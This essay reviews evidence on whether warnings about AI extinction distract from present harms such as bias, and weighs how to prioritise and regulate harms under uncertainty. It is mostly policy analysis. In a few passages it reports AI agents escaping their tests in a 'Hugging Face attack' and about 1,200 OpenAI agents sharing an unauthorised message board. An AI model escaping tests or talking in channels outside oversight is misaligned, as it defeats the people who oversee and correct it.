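The claim that talk of future catastrophe distracts from present harm is about cause and effect, so evidence can test it. The warnings might affect the public, legislators, and those who fund and do research differently, so the claim has to be tested separately for each group. Each test compares what happened with what would have happened without the warnings. Suppose newspapers published 100 articles about biased algorithms last year and 150 this year, but would have published 200 this year if stories about extinction hadn't taken up the space. The warnings would have distracted newspapers from present harm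 even though coverage of it rose.

### Five headlines about extinction

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of future AI catastrophe distracts the public from present harm. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, the first with 3,000 Americans, the second with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third with 4,800 Americans.

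Hoes and Gilardi showed some participants five headlines, each with an opening text, about existential risks from AI. Others saw five about immediate risks or five about benefits, and a control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the content would differ between groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how significant they would be.

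The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed the average rating. The figure in brackets is the P value, corrected for the number of hypotheses. The P value is the probability of getting an effect at least that large if the headlines did nothing. Researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as significant.

| What people rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 (<0.01) | – | +0.25 (0.01) |
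| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 (<0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

Reading about extinction made people more worried about extinction, and in most comparisons it also made them slightly more worried about immediate harms. The exception is a fall of 0.42 points in the second study, which narrowly missed significance. The third study used the same scale and found no fall, and its uncorrected P value implies a margin of error from about −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes a fall as large as 0.42. The format may explain some of the difference, because participants rated one statement of each kind in the second study and all of them in the third. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and 69 tests of effects that don't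 exist would produce three or four significant results by chance on average, so one borderline result that the third study didn't reproduce is weak evidence of distraction.

In the third study, participants also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. Surprisingly, they rated the impact of the two kinds about equally. A ten-point scale may not leave enough room to separate a serious harm from human extinction.

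### What one reading can't show

The five headlines only slightly raised the belief that AI could cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a scale spanning four points, or 7% of its range. In the third study, which used a ten-point scale, the increase was no longer significant. If five headlines hardly change what people think about extinction, they are unlikely to change much else. Someone who reads such stories every week for three years might react differently.

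The experiment also didn't test the most plausible cause of distraction, which is competition for space. An editor who puts extinction on the front page has to move another story, but participants who read about extinction didn't have to miss a story about bias. Ratings have a similar weakness, because people can rate every danger highly without having to choose between them. The first two studies also asked participants to rank outcomes, but the published test of distraction uses the ratings.

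Hoes's own claim is more cautious than the paper's title. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, she says that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present ones. The experiments can't support a much stronger claim.

### Searches and polls

Search records cover months of exposure instead of a few minutes. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, based partly on an online analysis from late 2023. That analysis compared Google searches before and after the spring of that year, when an open letter called for a pause in AI development and hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement about extinction.

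The analysis estimated how searches about existential risk affected searches for 14 present-day topics, advocates and organisations, after allowing for general interest in AI. Ten of the estimates were indistinguishable from zero. Two were positive, including one for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software. The two negative ones were for AI ethics (−0.1 standard deviations) and copyright (−0.3), though most people who look up copyright aren't thinking about AI. All 14 estimates rest on the assumption that nothing else affected both kinds of search, which is unlikely.

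The analyst works in AI governance and is closer to the people who warn about extinction than to their critics. One of Swoboda's co-authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter calling for a pause. Both have a reason to want the distraction claim to be false, and this could have influenced the choice of which topics to count. But the analyst published the unfavourable estimates and described each strand of evidence as weak, and a critic could repeat the count with different topics.

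A second surge of warnings came in September 2026. Leading AI companies called for a slowdown, and an Anthropic researcher resigned over fears that AI could wipe out humanity. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 69% of Americans said they had followed the companies' calls, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. In the same poll, 39% thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August, though a three-point change in a poll of 1,277 people could easily be chance.

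Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published ten days later, found 73% of Americans concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Yet 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, almost the same share as in March. Asked to choose, 52% worried more about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* reports that an Associated Press poll that month found about two-thirds of Democrats highly concerned about AI's environmental effects, up from about half in 2025.

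Americans heard many warnings about extinction without becoming noticeably less worried about everyday harm. But the polls can't show how worried they would have been without those warnings. The warnings could have slightly reduced worry about present harm while new data centres and the attack on Hugging Face kept it high.

### Which messages win a contest

People who call talk of catastrophe a distraction usually assume that catastrophe is the more gripping subject. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar idea by surveying 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. The survey used 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time.

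This method prevents people from calling everything important. Jobs ranked first on average, and children also ranked high. Existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups. By contrast, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 poll in which 70% of American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. People can agree with that statement without putting extinction ahead of jobs.

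Trippenbach and colleagues work on mobilising the public and want stronger rules against AI risks, including extinction. They recommend talking about jobs and children to win those rules. They therefore have no obvious motive to make existential risk look unpopular, but they do have a professional interest in finding that the right message matters. Three messages per theme is also a small sample. One message, about an AI therapist who made the speaker doubt reality, did so badly that it pulled down the average for mental health, and a single bad message about extinction could have lowered that theme's average too.

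The contest measured what people found compelling, not whether they would sign a petition or phone a politician. It also didn't test whether hearing about extinction makes someone care less about jobs. But extinction lost to jobs and children in a direct comparison, so it is less likely to distract people by displacing those concerns from their minds.

### What journalists and legislators did

Editors and ministers may respond to different things than the public does. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction, arguing that Hoes and Gilardi's result is evidence against the claim that individuals are distracted, but doesn't settle what happens to political agendas, funding and regulation. The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can obscure documented harms.

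*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), which sorted news coverage of AI from 27 countries by type of risk, found that existential risks were a small part of the total. Harms to society received the most coverage, followed by legal and rights-related risks, cognitive risks and unsafe content. Only environmental risks received less coverage than existential ones, which makes them a reasonable place to look for a neglected present harm. But the ranking can't show whether articles about extinction displaced articles about the environment or editors were simply less interested in the subject.

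Governments' record after the 2023 warnings is mixed. President Biden's executive order on AI that October dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. At the British government's AI Safety Summit in November, three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered threats to democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said existing international processes and national policies were better suited to dealing with bias and misinformation, which is a reasonable division of labour if they do deal with those problems.

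Swoboda and colleagues point to California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. That example is weaker now, because California and New York both adopted laws on catastrophic risk in 2025. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, cites these laws as signs that political goals have shifted away from harms the public already suffers. Silva also notes that most leading developers, with the exceptions of NVIDIA and Cohere, have safety frameworks that set thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control but none for racial discrimination.

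These frameworks do have a gap, but distraction may not have caused it. Without the fear of catastrophe, the companies might have written rules about discrimination, or they might have written no frameworks at all. The same is true of the new state laws. To show that those laws displaced work on present harms, someone would have to find, for example, a bill on hiring software that a committee dropped to make time for them.

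People worried about AI safety and people worried about AI ethics can also help each other. Arvind Narayanan, the Princeton computer scientist who criticised extinction probabilities, said in 2025 that he had been wrong to think talk of future catastrophe distracts from present harm. He had seen many cases since Biden's order in which the two groups benefited from each other's efforts, despite their reluctance to work together. His change of mind is informative because he still rejects the probabilities, though it is one observer's judgement.

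### Grants and papers

Claims that talk of future catastrophe diverts money from present harms are often made confidently. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) states that policy attention and funding "are diverted" towards governing a threat that doesn't yet exist. But the evidence it lists is about AI's progress and finances, and can't show what funders would otherwise have paid for.

The available grant records make it hard to believe that warnings of future catastrophe left work on present harms short of money in 2023. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, after the first surge of warnings, it gave the League $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. That November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms, without saying by when. But foundations take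 months to decide on grants, so some decisions may have predated the warnings, and nobody knows whether the sums would have been larger without them.

*The Algorithmic Blind Spot* (Karthikeyan and Boudourides, 2026) counts grants and policy documents for two fields of similar size, one on whether AI systems could have moral status or rights and the other on how to reduce algorithmic bias.

| | Moral status of AI | Reducing bias |
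|---|---|---|
| Publications | 9,694 | 8,769 |
| Grants per 100 publications | 14 | 43 |
| Policy documents per 100 publications | 1.4 | 10.3 |

Compared with the robot rights researchers, the bias researchers had three times as many grants per publication and seven times as many policy documents. Karthikeyan and Boudourides think speculative questions get too much attention, but in their data funders and officials strongly prefer the documented harm. They accept that they haven't shown that speculative questions displace attention to present harm. Their comparison also counts grants, not dollars, and philosophy needs less money than laboratory work. It is only indirect evidence about talk of extinction, because robot rights are a different speculative topic with different backers.

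Conference papers give a better view of research effort. Silva used language models to classify 69,290 papers accepted by ten leading conferences from 2020 to 2025. Safety research grew from 0.5% of papers to 6.4% and overtook ethics, whose share stayed between 5% and 7%. The conferences nearly tripled in size over those years, from 6,946 papers to 20,160, so the number of ethics papers must have at least doubled:

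lowest possible growth = (5% × 20,160) ÷ (7% × 6,946) ≈ 2.1

Silva concludes that safety has overshadowed ethics. The figures show that safety has grown much faster, but not that it took ethics' place, since its gain came mostly from the share of papers about neither. Ethics might still have grown faster without the competition. Silva's safety category also includes interpreting advanced models and preventing their misuse, so the 6.4% does not measure work on extinction alone.

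The content of the papers is stronger evidence for Silva's view. Direct harm to society comes up in 78% of the ethics papers but only 11% of the safety papers, and 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mention race. A student who chooses safety over ethics is therefore likely to study different harms, but the counts don't show how many safety students would otherwise have chosen ethics.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, found 2,874 papers purely on safety, 2,959 purely on ethics and 609 on both, with 83% of collaborations staying within one camp. This separation doesn't establish that few researchers have left one camp for the other, because co-authorship only shows who works together at a given time. They also found that half of the researchers with at least two papers had used the vocabulary of both.

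### What remains untested

Only the claim that talk of future catastrophe distracts the public has been tested under controlled conditions, and the results point against it, at least for brief exposure. Legislative and funding records contradict the extreme claim that warnings of extinction left present harms without laws or money. The moderate claim, that present harms would have received more without the warnings, is still unproven. So is the opposing claim that the warnings brought attention that present harms would never otherwise have had.

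Researchers could test whether warnings of catastrophe divert money from present harms, much as economists studied the effects of Facebook's arrival at colleges. Foundations began funding work on existential risk at different times, and some never have. If the warnings divert money, a foundation's grants for work on bias, surveillance and labour should fall, or grow more slowly, after it starts funding work on existential risk, compared with grants at similar foundations that haven't started. The comparison would be imperfect because foundations choose when to start, but most large American foundations have to publish their grants, so researchers could get the data.

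## How researchers and critics decide which harms come first

Even if warnings of catastrophe don't distract anyone from present harms, a foundation with $10 million for work on AI has to decide how to divide it, and a minister with time for one bill has to choose its subject. People who put present harms first usually argue that these harms already have victims, that someone can be blamed for them and that there is evidence of them, while those who put future harms first point to their scale, their irreversibility and the danger of waiting.

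### The case for present harms

In March 2023, Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and two colleagues made the best-known case for putting present harms first, in reply to the open letter calling for a pause in AI development. They wrote that the letter focused on imaginary digital minds while companies were exploiting workers, taking people's data, flooding the internet with synthetic media and concentrating power. They wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and hold them responsible for what their systems produce.

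Accountability is a strong reason to address existing harms first because it doesn't depend on the size of the harm. Australia's government had to refund the money it had taken illegally through Robodebt, even if research on future AI could have prevented more suffering for the same sum. But the duty falls on whoever did the harm. A foundation that had no part in Robodebt owes its victims no refund, so it may spend its money where it does the most good.

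Helping named victims first also has practical advantages, because a victim can testify and an official can check whether the remedy reached her. But many present harms have no identifiable victims. Nobody will know which people died from the turbine exhaust in Southaven, or which applicants would have got the job if the software had been fair. A rule of helping named victims first would neglect these people as well as future victims.

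*Humanity in the Age of AI* ranks harms by evidence in a table that puts job losses, biased systems and concentrated power on an "observable" level, and misaligned superintelligence and self-improving AI on a "speculative" one. But the table's entry for job losses, "300M+ jobs at risk", is a projection. Its entry for power, that four firms control 90% of computing capacity, describes a situation that may lead to harm rather than a harm itself. The harm to workers observed so far, such as the gap in young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI, is much smaller and less certain.

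The same paper argues that 60 years without a self-improving machine should make us more sceptical that one will come. This argument is only as strong as our reason to expect one by now. Suppose someone gives the idea a 10% chance of being right. If they think a correct idea would have had an 80% chance of producing such a machine by now, their estimate should drop to about 2%. If they think that chance was only 5%, their estimate should drop to about 9.5%. Since computers were far too weak for most of those 60 years, the 5% figure seems closer to the truth.

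Evidence also accumulates faster for some harms than for others. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, give an example from research on bias. Developers can easily train a language model not to insult a group of people and test whether they have succeeded. But the model may still associate the group with worse jobs or character traits, which is harder to detect. Ranking harms by existing evidence would therefore neglect some present harms as well as future ones.

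### Suspicion of the industry

Critics also distrust the people who give the warnings. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that those who promise salvation through AI and those who predict doom both advertise it as enormously powerful. Müller and Spielkamp make a related argument in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI − not on AGI and Longtermist Abstractions*, written for the European campaign group AlgorithmWatch. They say extinction is a convenient subject for AI companies because it doesn't threaten their profits, which are safe as long as AI stays controllable and would no longer matter if AI killed everyone.

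A company's motive for repeating a warning doesn't show whether the warning is true. Some people who warn about AI have little to sell. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about its dangers. Rules against catastrophe can also cost companies money. OpenAI, Google and Meta all objected to SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models. Their objections fit the suspicion that companies like to talk about catastrophe when it costs them nothing, but not the claim that attention to catastrophe doesn't threaten their profits.

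### The case for future harms

In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement gives no argument or probability, and it doesn't rank extinction above fraud or discrimination.

The most obvious criterion is scale. About 8 billion people are alive, so a 1% chance of extinction means an expected loss of 80 million lives. Müller and Spielkamp object to this kind of arithmetic, especially when it includes future generations. Their target is longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate our decisions. They argue that if the number of future people is practically infinite, even a tiny chance of extinction outweighs any present injustice, and people's rights no longer count.

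Their objection works well when the probability is tiny. At one in a billion, the expected loss among people alive today is eight lives, about as many as the Southaven turbines would kill in two years on the lowest estimate. Counting a trillion future people raises it to 1,000, so the case depends on people who may never exist. But at 1%, the expected loss is 80 million lives, an enormous problem even without counting future people. The dispute is then about whether 1% is a reasonable estimate, and Müller and Spielkamp are right that surveys of experts can't settle that.

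Irreversibility is a better reason than scale for treating extinction differently. Governments usually learn about safety from accidents, as when they change the rules after a plane crash, but nobody would be left to correct the mistake after extinction. A death in Southaven is as irreversible for the victim, but other people can still fit better filters.

Another reason to put a harm first is that waiting can make precautions harder to take, long before a disaster happens. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) uses the internet as an example. The internet's designers chose conventions that suited a small community of people who trusted each other. In 1988 a student released a program, meant only to count connected machines, that compromised 5% to 10% of them within a day. By then the insecure conventions were already hard to replace, and replacing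 them became harder as businesses and governments connected.

The example shows that early choices can last, but not how much money better choices would have saved. Bommasani and colleagues say that the missed opportunity costs the United States millions of dollars a year, but they also put consumers' losses at 0.9% to 4.1% of national income. Even the lower percentage would be more than $250 billion, so the two figures can't describe the same cost. A more secure design might also have slowed the network's growth and delayed its benefits.

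Uncertainty can be a reason to study a harm first. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. Bengio and colleagues dropped these subjects from the 2026 edition to focus on "emerging risks" from the most capable systems. They argued that careful analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and that other bodies, such as a United Nations panel, would examine the wider effects.

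This is a sensible way to allocate research, since another study of something we already know adds little. But it's a poor way to allocate money for fixing harms, because we often know how to fix the ones we understand well. Even within the narrower scope, Bengio and colleagues cover scams and fake sexual images, which already have victims.

### Rules that serve both

The lawyers Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024) argue in *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that governments don't need to choose between present and future harms, because many of the same rules would reduce both. For example, if developers have to let testers attack a model before release, the testers can look for both racist answers and instructions for making weapons. Liability for driverless car accidents would make developers more careful in general. Tokson and colleagues also think that people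 who want regulation will get none if they can't agree on why AI is dangerous.

Many of the same regulatory tools, such as inspectors, incident reports and access to company records, can help address both concrete and speculative harms. But testing whether a model gives instructions for making weapons won't reveal that a welfare office is averaging people's incomes wrongly, and refunding illegal debts won't make a future model easier to control. A regulator with 50 inspectors still has to decide how many to send to welfare offices and how many to AI laboratories.

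Safeguards can also conflict. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) cites a finding that methods for reducing toxic language have biased models against marginalised groups. It also cites a proof that training a model both to protect people's data and to resist manipulation is harder than training it to do either alone.

Open models cause a larger conflict. Tokson and colleagues think rules on present harms might deter developers from releasing models openly, and they count this as an advantage because open models are hard to regulate. Researchers who worry about concentrated power often want models to be open, so that a university or a small country can avoid depending on an American company. A broader law alone can't satisfy both groups.

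### Lazar's technological horizon

Seth Lazar, the philosopher who credits early research with limiting algorithmic bias, thinks we should prepare for future harm, but only as far ahead as what he calls the technological horizon. This horizon covers the possible worlds that we can understand reasonably well from today's AI and institutions.

Because nobody can predict what AI will do to society, he asks which features of a plausible system would make good or bad outcomes more likely if companies released it as it is. For example, AI agents that can shop and book travel would probably reach most people through a few large platforms, which would tend to give those platforms more power. That tendency is a reason to design agents that work for their users, even though competition or new laws might stop the platforms from gaining that power.

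Lazar gives four conditions under which it is especially important to act ahead of harm:

- the technology is improving rapidly;
- a discovery could reach the whole of society soon after researchers make it;
- the possible outcomes range from very good to very bad;
- people have some means of influencing the outcome in advance.

He thinks AI meets all four but admits the second is contentious. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that society adopts even very capable technologies slowly, which would give governments time to watch and respond. Lazar replies that companies can upgrade an AI product for hundreds of millions of people overnight. Both arguments are partly right, because a chatbot can get a new model overnight, but a hospital may take years to change how its doctors work. AI can also do harm before any customer adopts it, as the agents in the Hugging Face attack did during a test.

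The first condition is also in tension with the horizon. Rapid progress makes preparation more urgent, but it also reduces how far ahead we can see, because today's systems and institutions become a worse guide to the future. Lazar suspects that even an AI that transformed every part of society would lie within the horizon, because the same companies would probably build it with similar methods. That is reasonable if such an AI arrives within a few years, but less convincing if less powerful systems change the economy and the government first.

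His conditions help a government decide whether to look ahead, but not how much to spend. The government still has to compare what it finds with the harms it already knows about.

### From present harms to catastrophe

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University who also works for Google DeepMind, rejects the assumption that present harms and existential risk are separate subjects. Most discussion of existential risk concerns what she calls decisive risk, in which a very powerful AI causes a sudden catastrophe. She thinks a catastrophe could also be accumulative. In her example, years of manipulation, surveillance, insecure devices and economic disruption weaken a society until it collapses after a shock, such as a cyberattack on power grids, from which a healthier society would have recovered.

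Müller and Spielkamp describe a similar route, in which human rights violations erode democracy, countries then fail to cooperate, and humanity can't deal with threats to its existence. They think longtermists neglect such routes because a rogue AI is easier to model. They admit that establishing this bias would take research.

A long chain of events can be unlikely even if it begins with something real. If each of the three later steps had a 30% chance of following from the one before, the whole chain would have a 2.7% chance of happening. The critics who call a rogue AI speculative should apply the same standard to the accumulative view. It is also hard to say what evidence would count against that view, since societies have always had injustice and propaganda, and most have survived them for a long time.

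The advantage of focusing on accumulative risk is that each step towards collapse is harmful even if the next one never happens. A government that protects people from unlawful surveillance does some good whether or not the surveillance would have led to collapse. Precautions against a decisive catastrophe may bring no other benefit, although some do, such as better defences against hackers. Accumulative risk is therefore another good reason to deal with present harms, but it doesn't replace work on systems that escape their developers' control.

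### Two fields that rarely meet

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected 3,555 papers published up to July 2025 to find out how ethics and safety researchers treat each other's concerns. The 1,775 ethics papers came from two leading conferences, and the 1,780 safety papers came from peer-reviewed venues, laboratories and individual researchers. They used a language model to score how directly each paper engaged with the other field and how much it combined the two fields' ideas.

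| How the paper treats the other field | Papers |
|---|---|
| Disengagement: little or no discussion of it | 95.4% |
| Coexistence: combines some concerns without examining the disagreements | 72 papers |
| Bridging: examines the disagreements and looks for joint work | 59 papers |
| Confrontation: rejects its approach | 32 papers |

The first figure shows that the fields seldom discuss each other, but it doesn't show that they are hostile. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the other side, yet their scores can't distinguish a refusal from an omission. A paper on how to stop a robot misreading a road sign would count as disengaged even though it had no reason to discuss discrimination.

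The smaller figures depend on difficult judgements. When the researchers scored 272 papers themselves, their agreement with the model was only moderate (Cohen's kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combining ideas). It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their scores, so the higher kappas aren't an independent check.

Only 1.5% of ethics papers confronted the safety field, though this was more than four times the share of safety papers that confronted ethics. The dangers of many AI systems acting together matter to both fields, but only six papers that engaged with the other field discussed them. A year after the collection of papers ended, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents were sharing an unauthorised message board.

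The clearest change of position in 2026 came from leading AI companies, which called for a slowdown in September after years of racing each other. The attack on Hugging Face in July may have persuaded them, although a company that expects regulation also has a reason to help shape it. Narayanan had already withdrawn his claim that talk of catastrophe is a distraction, but he hasn't accepted the estimates of its probability. Other critics haven't moved that far. In 2026, Silva argued that safety has overshadowed ethics, and Karthikeyan and Boudourides argued that speculative questions get too much attention.

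Neither side had a decisive reason to change its priorities after the attack. It is evidence that capable agents can escape their tests, as people worried about future harm had warned. It is also a present harm with a named victim and a company that can be held responsible, the kind of harm Gebru and Bender want governments to deal with.

### How much proof to require

Waiting for proof would be a mistake if a cheap safeguard could prevent a huge loss, and acting on a mere possibility would be a mistake if the safeguard were expensive and seldom worked. The earlier calculation for a $10 billion safeguard, which broke even at 2%, used a simple rule that takes account of both:

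act if probability × loss × share prevented > cost

If a safeguard costs 1 unit, the disaster would cost 1,000 and the safeguard would prevent a tenth of the expected loss, it is worth buying when the disaster's probability exceeds 1%:

threshold = 1 ÷ (1,000 × 0.1) = 1%

The minister doesn't need to think the disaster is likely, or even that it has a 5% chance. But the threshold is very sensitive to the other numbers.

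| Cost | Loss | Share prevented | Act if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10% | 1% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 50% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1% | 10% |
| 1 | 100 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 10,000 | 10% | 0.1% |

Arguments about AI usually concern how likely a harm is, but how much of that risk a policy would remove may be just as uncertain. Experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues expected safeguards to cut the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI roughly in half, but the survey didn't specify the safeguards. Someone who believes the risk of catastrophe is 5% could still reasonably oppose a law that would remove only one-hundredth of that risk.

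A harm that is already happening has a probability close to 100%, so the case for acting on it depends only on the size of the loss, the share of it that a measure would prevent, and the measure's cost. Most of Southaven's turbines lack catalysts that, over 30 years, would prevent damage worth about 1.5 times their cost.

A safeguard that passes the test can still rank below another measure. With a 5% chance of disaster, the safeguard in the first row prevents an expected loss of 5 for each unit spent. If another measure costs 1 and prevents half of a documented harm worth 20, it prevents a loss of 10. The documented harm should come first, although the possible disaster is 50 times larger. If the chance of disaster were 15%, the safeguard should come first. The rule therefore doesn't favour present or future harms in general.

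It also treats every loss as a quantity that people can trade off against other losses or gains. Müller and Spielkamp think that benefits elsewhere can't simply outweigh a violation of basic rights, and anyone who agrees will want to deal with some harms before making the calculation.

### When nobody knows the probability

Applying the rule requires a probability, and for the largest harms there may be only a range. Suppose credible estimates for the disaster in the first row run from 0.1% to 10%. At 0.1%, the safeguard prevents an expected loss of 0.1, for a net loss of 0.9. At 10%, it prevents an expected loss of 10, for a net gain of 9.

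A minister who wants to avoid the worse mistake will buy the safeguard, because wasting 0.9 is better than missing a gain of 9. But that decision depends on the highest credible estimate. If it were 1.5%, the most she could miss would be 0.5, and she should keep the money. The highest estimate often comes from the person with the most unusual views, so this method gives that person a great deal of influence. If the minister accepts any estimate, every frightening story will justify a safeguard, and a story in which the safeguard delays a medicine that would have stopped a deadly epidemic will justify rejecting it.

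She could also wait for research. If the 0.1% and 10% estimates are equally likely to be right, buying the safeguard now has an expected gain of 4.05. If she could learn from research which estimate was right, she could wait and buy only if it was 10%, for an expected gain of 4.5. Waiting is better if she loses nothing by the delay. But if the delay made the safeguard a tenth less effective, the expected gain from waiting would fall to 4, and buying now would be better.

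So even a small loss from delay can outweigh the value of better information. The example also overstates the value of research, because a real study would cost money and probably wouldn't settle the question. But a safeguard that officials can add just as easily next year can usually wait.

The strength of evidence needed also depends on the action. A ban that cost 100 and prevented 90% of a loss of 1,000 would be justified only if the probability of that loss were above 11%. A rule that made companies publish their test results might cost 0.02 and prevent only 1% of the loss, so the probability would need to be only above 0.2%. Disclosure would also narrow the range of estimates, a benefit the calculation leaves out. It is therefore usually right to require disclosure on weak evidence but to restrict a technology only on stronger evidence.

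### Precaution and its problems

The precautionary principle is the best-known answer to uncertainty, but people use the name for very different rules. Under the version that governments adopted at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio, lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures where damage could be serious or irreversible. This version rules out only the demand for certainty. It is compatible with the threshold rule, because judging a measure cost-effective still requires some idea of what it costs and achieves.

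Stronger versions of the precautionary principle require whoever wants to introduce a technology to show that it is safe. Sunstein objects that this would forbid every course of action, including precautions. A hospital that refuses a brain-scan system until its maker proves it harmless will miss tumours that the system would have found. Using the system and refusing it both carry a risk of death, so the principle doesn't determine which choice is the precaution.

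The writer Nassim Taleb and his colleagues reserve strict precaution for ruin, meaning harm that spreads everywhere and can't be undone. A brain-scan system wouldn't qualify, since its mistakes affect one patient at a time. This restriction is useful, but somebody still has to decide which scenarios of ruin are credible. According to Casper and colleagues, Narayanan and Kapoor reject the precautionary principle and say that governments shouldn't base commitments on speculative estimates.

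### Evidence beyond past harm

In a report written after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and asked for advice, Bommasani and colleagues propose widening what counts as evidence instead of lowering the standard. They would count simulations, deliberate attacks on models and comparisons with other industries, as well as observed harm. They argue that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive damage.

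That example is weaker than it seems, because physicists can calculate a nuclear explosion from measured quantities, while nobody has a comparable theory of how a more capable AI would behave. The general point still holds, since a bad result in a realistic test is evidence even if nobody has been hurt. The strength of that evidence depends on how closely the test resembles real conditions.

Bommasani and colleagues' historical cases are more persuasive about secrecy. Researchers at ExxonMobil predicted global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company publicly called such predictions uncertain. Tobacco companies confirmed in their own research that smoking was dangerous, but paid for campaigns to cast doubt on the dangers. They conclude that governments should make AI companies disclose more, let outsiders check their claims, protect whistleblowers and collect reports of harm.

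In both cases the industry already had the evidence and the warnings were correct. The cases therefore support disclosure much better than they support restrictions on AI, because AI companies may not know themselves whether the warnings are correct. The comparison would have been fairer if it had included a false alarm, such as the 1999 forecast of the internet's electricity use. California's 2025 law on catastrophic risk largely follows the advice about disclosure. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

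### When a demand for evidence is a delay

Casper and colleagues warn that industries have often used the phrase "evidence-based policy" to postpone regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without reasonably positive evidence. In 2024 members of Congress opposed SB 1047 in similar terms. The newsletter Transformer noticed that many people who called for evidence-based AI policy were also sceptical of catastrophic risk and critical of the bill.

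The two demands can be worded similarly without being equally bad. A critic of the 1999 electricity forecast would have been right to ask for evidence before anyone built more coal-fired power stations. Casper and colleagues have better evidence about conflicts of interest. They report that 5 of the 17 people who wrote a prominent 2024 article calling for evidence-based AI policy had industry ties that it didn't disclose. The five included an executive at Meta and founders of AI companies. These ties are a reason to check the article's argument carefully, but they don't show that it is wrong. Several people who worked on the article later worked on the California report, which recommends much of the disclosure that Casper and colleagues want.

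Demands for proof can also delay action on present harms. Casper and colleagues quote Jacob Helberg, then an adviser at a Stanford University centre, who saw too little evidence of discrimination by AI to justify action against it and called such action "a solution in search of a problem". Companies hold most of the records needed to check his claim. A government that won't require disclosure until it has evidence of harm may wait indefinitely if it can't get that evidence without disclosure.

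Casper and colleagues argue that regulation should first aim to produce evidence. Their argument suggests a way to tell a sincere demand for proof from a delaying tactic. A sincere sceptic can say what evidence would be enough and will support the rules needed to collect it. A company that calls a risk unproven while keeping its test results secret deserves much less patience.

People who want restrictions should meet the same standard by saying what would persuade them to lift one. A legislature could require this by setting a restriction to expire after, say, three years and stating the criteria for renewing it. An end date would suit a rule that is easy to reintroduce, but it would be riskier for a safeguard against irreversible harm, because the safeguard may be the reason three years passed without a disaster.
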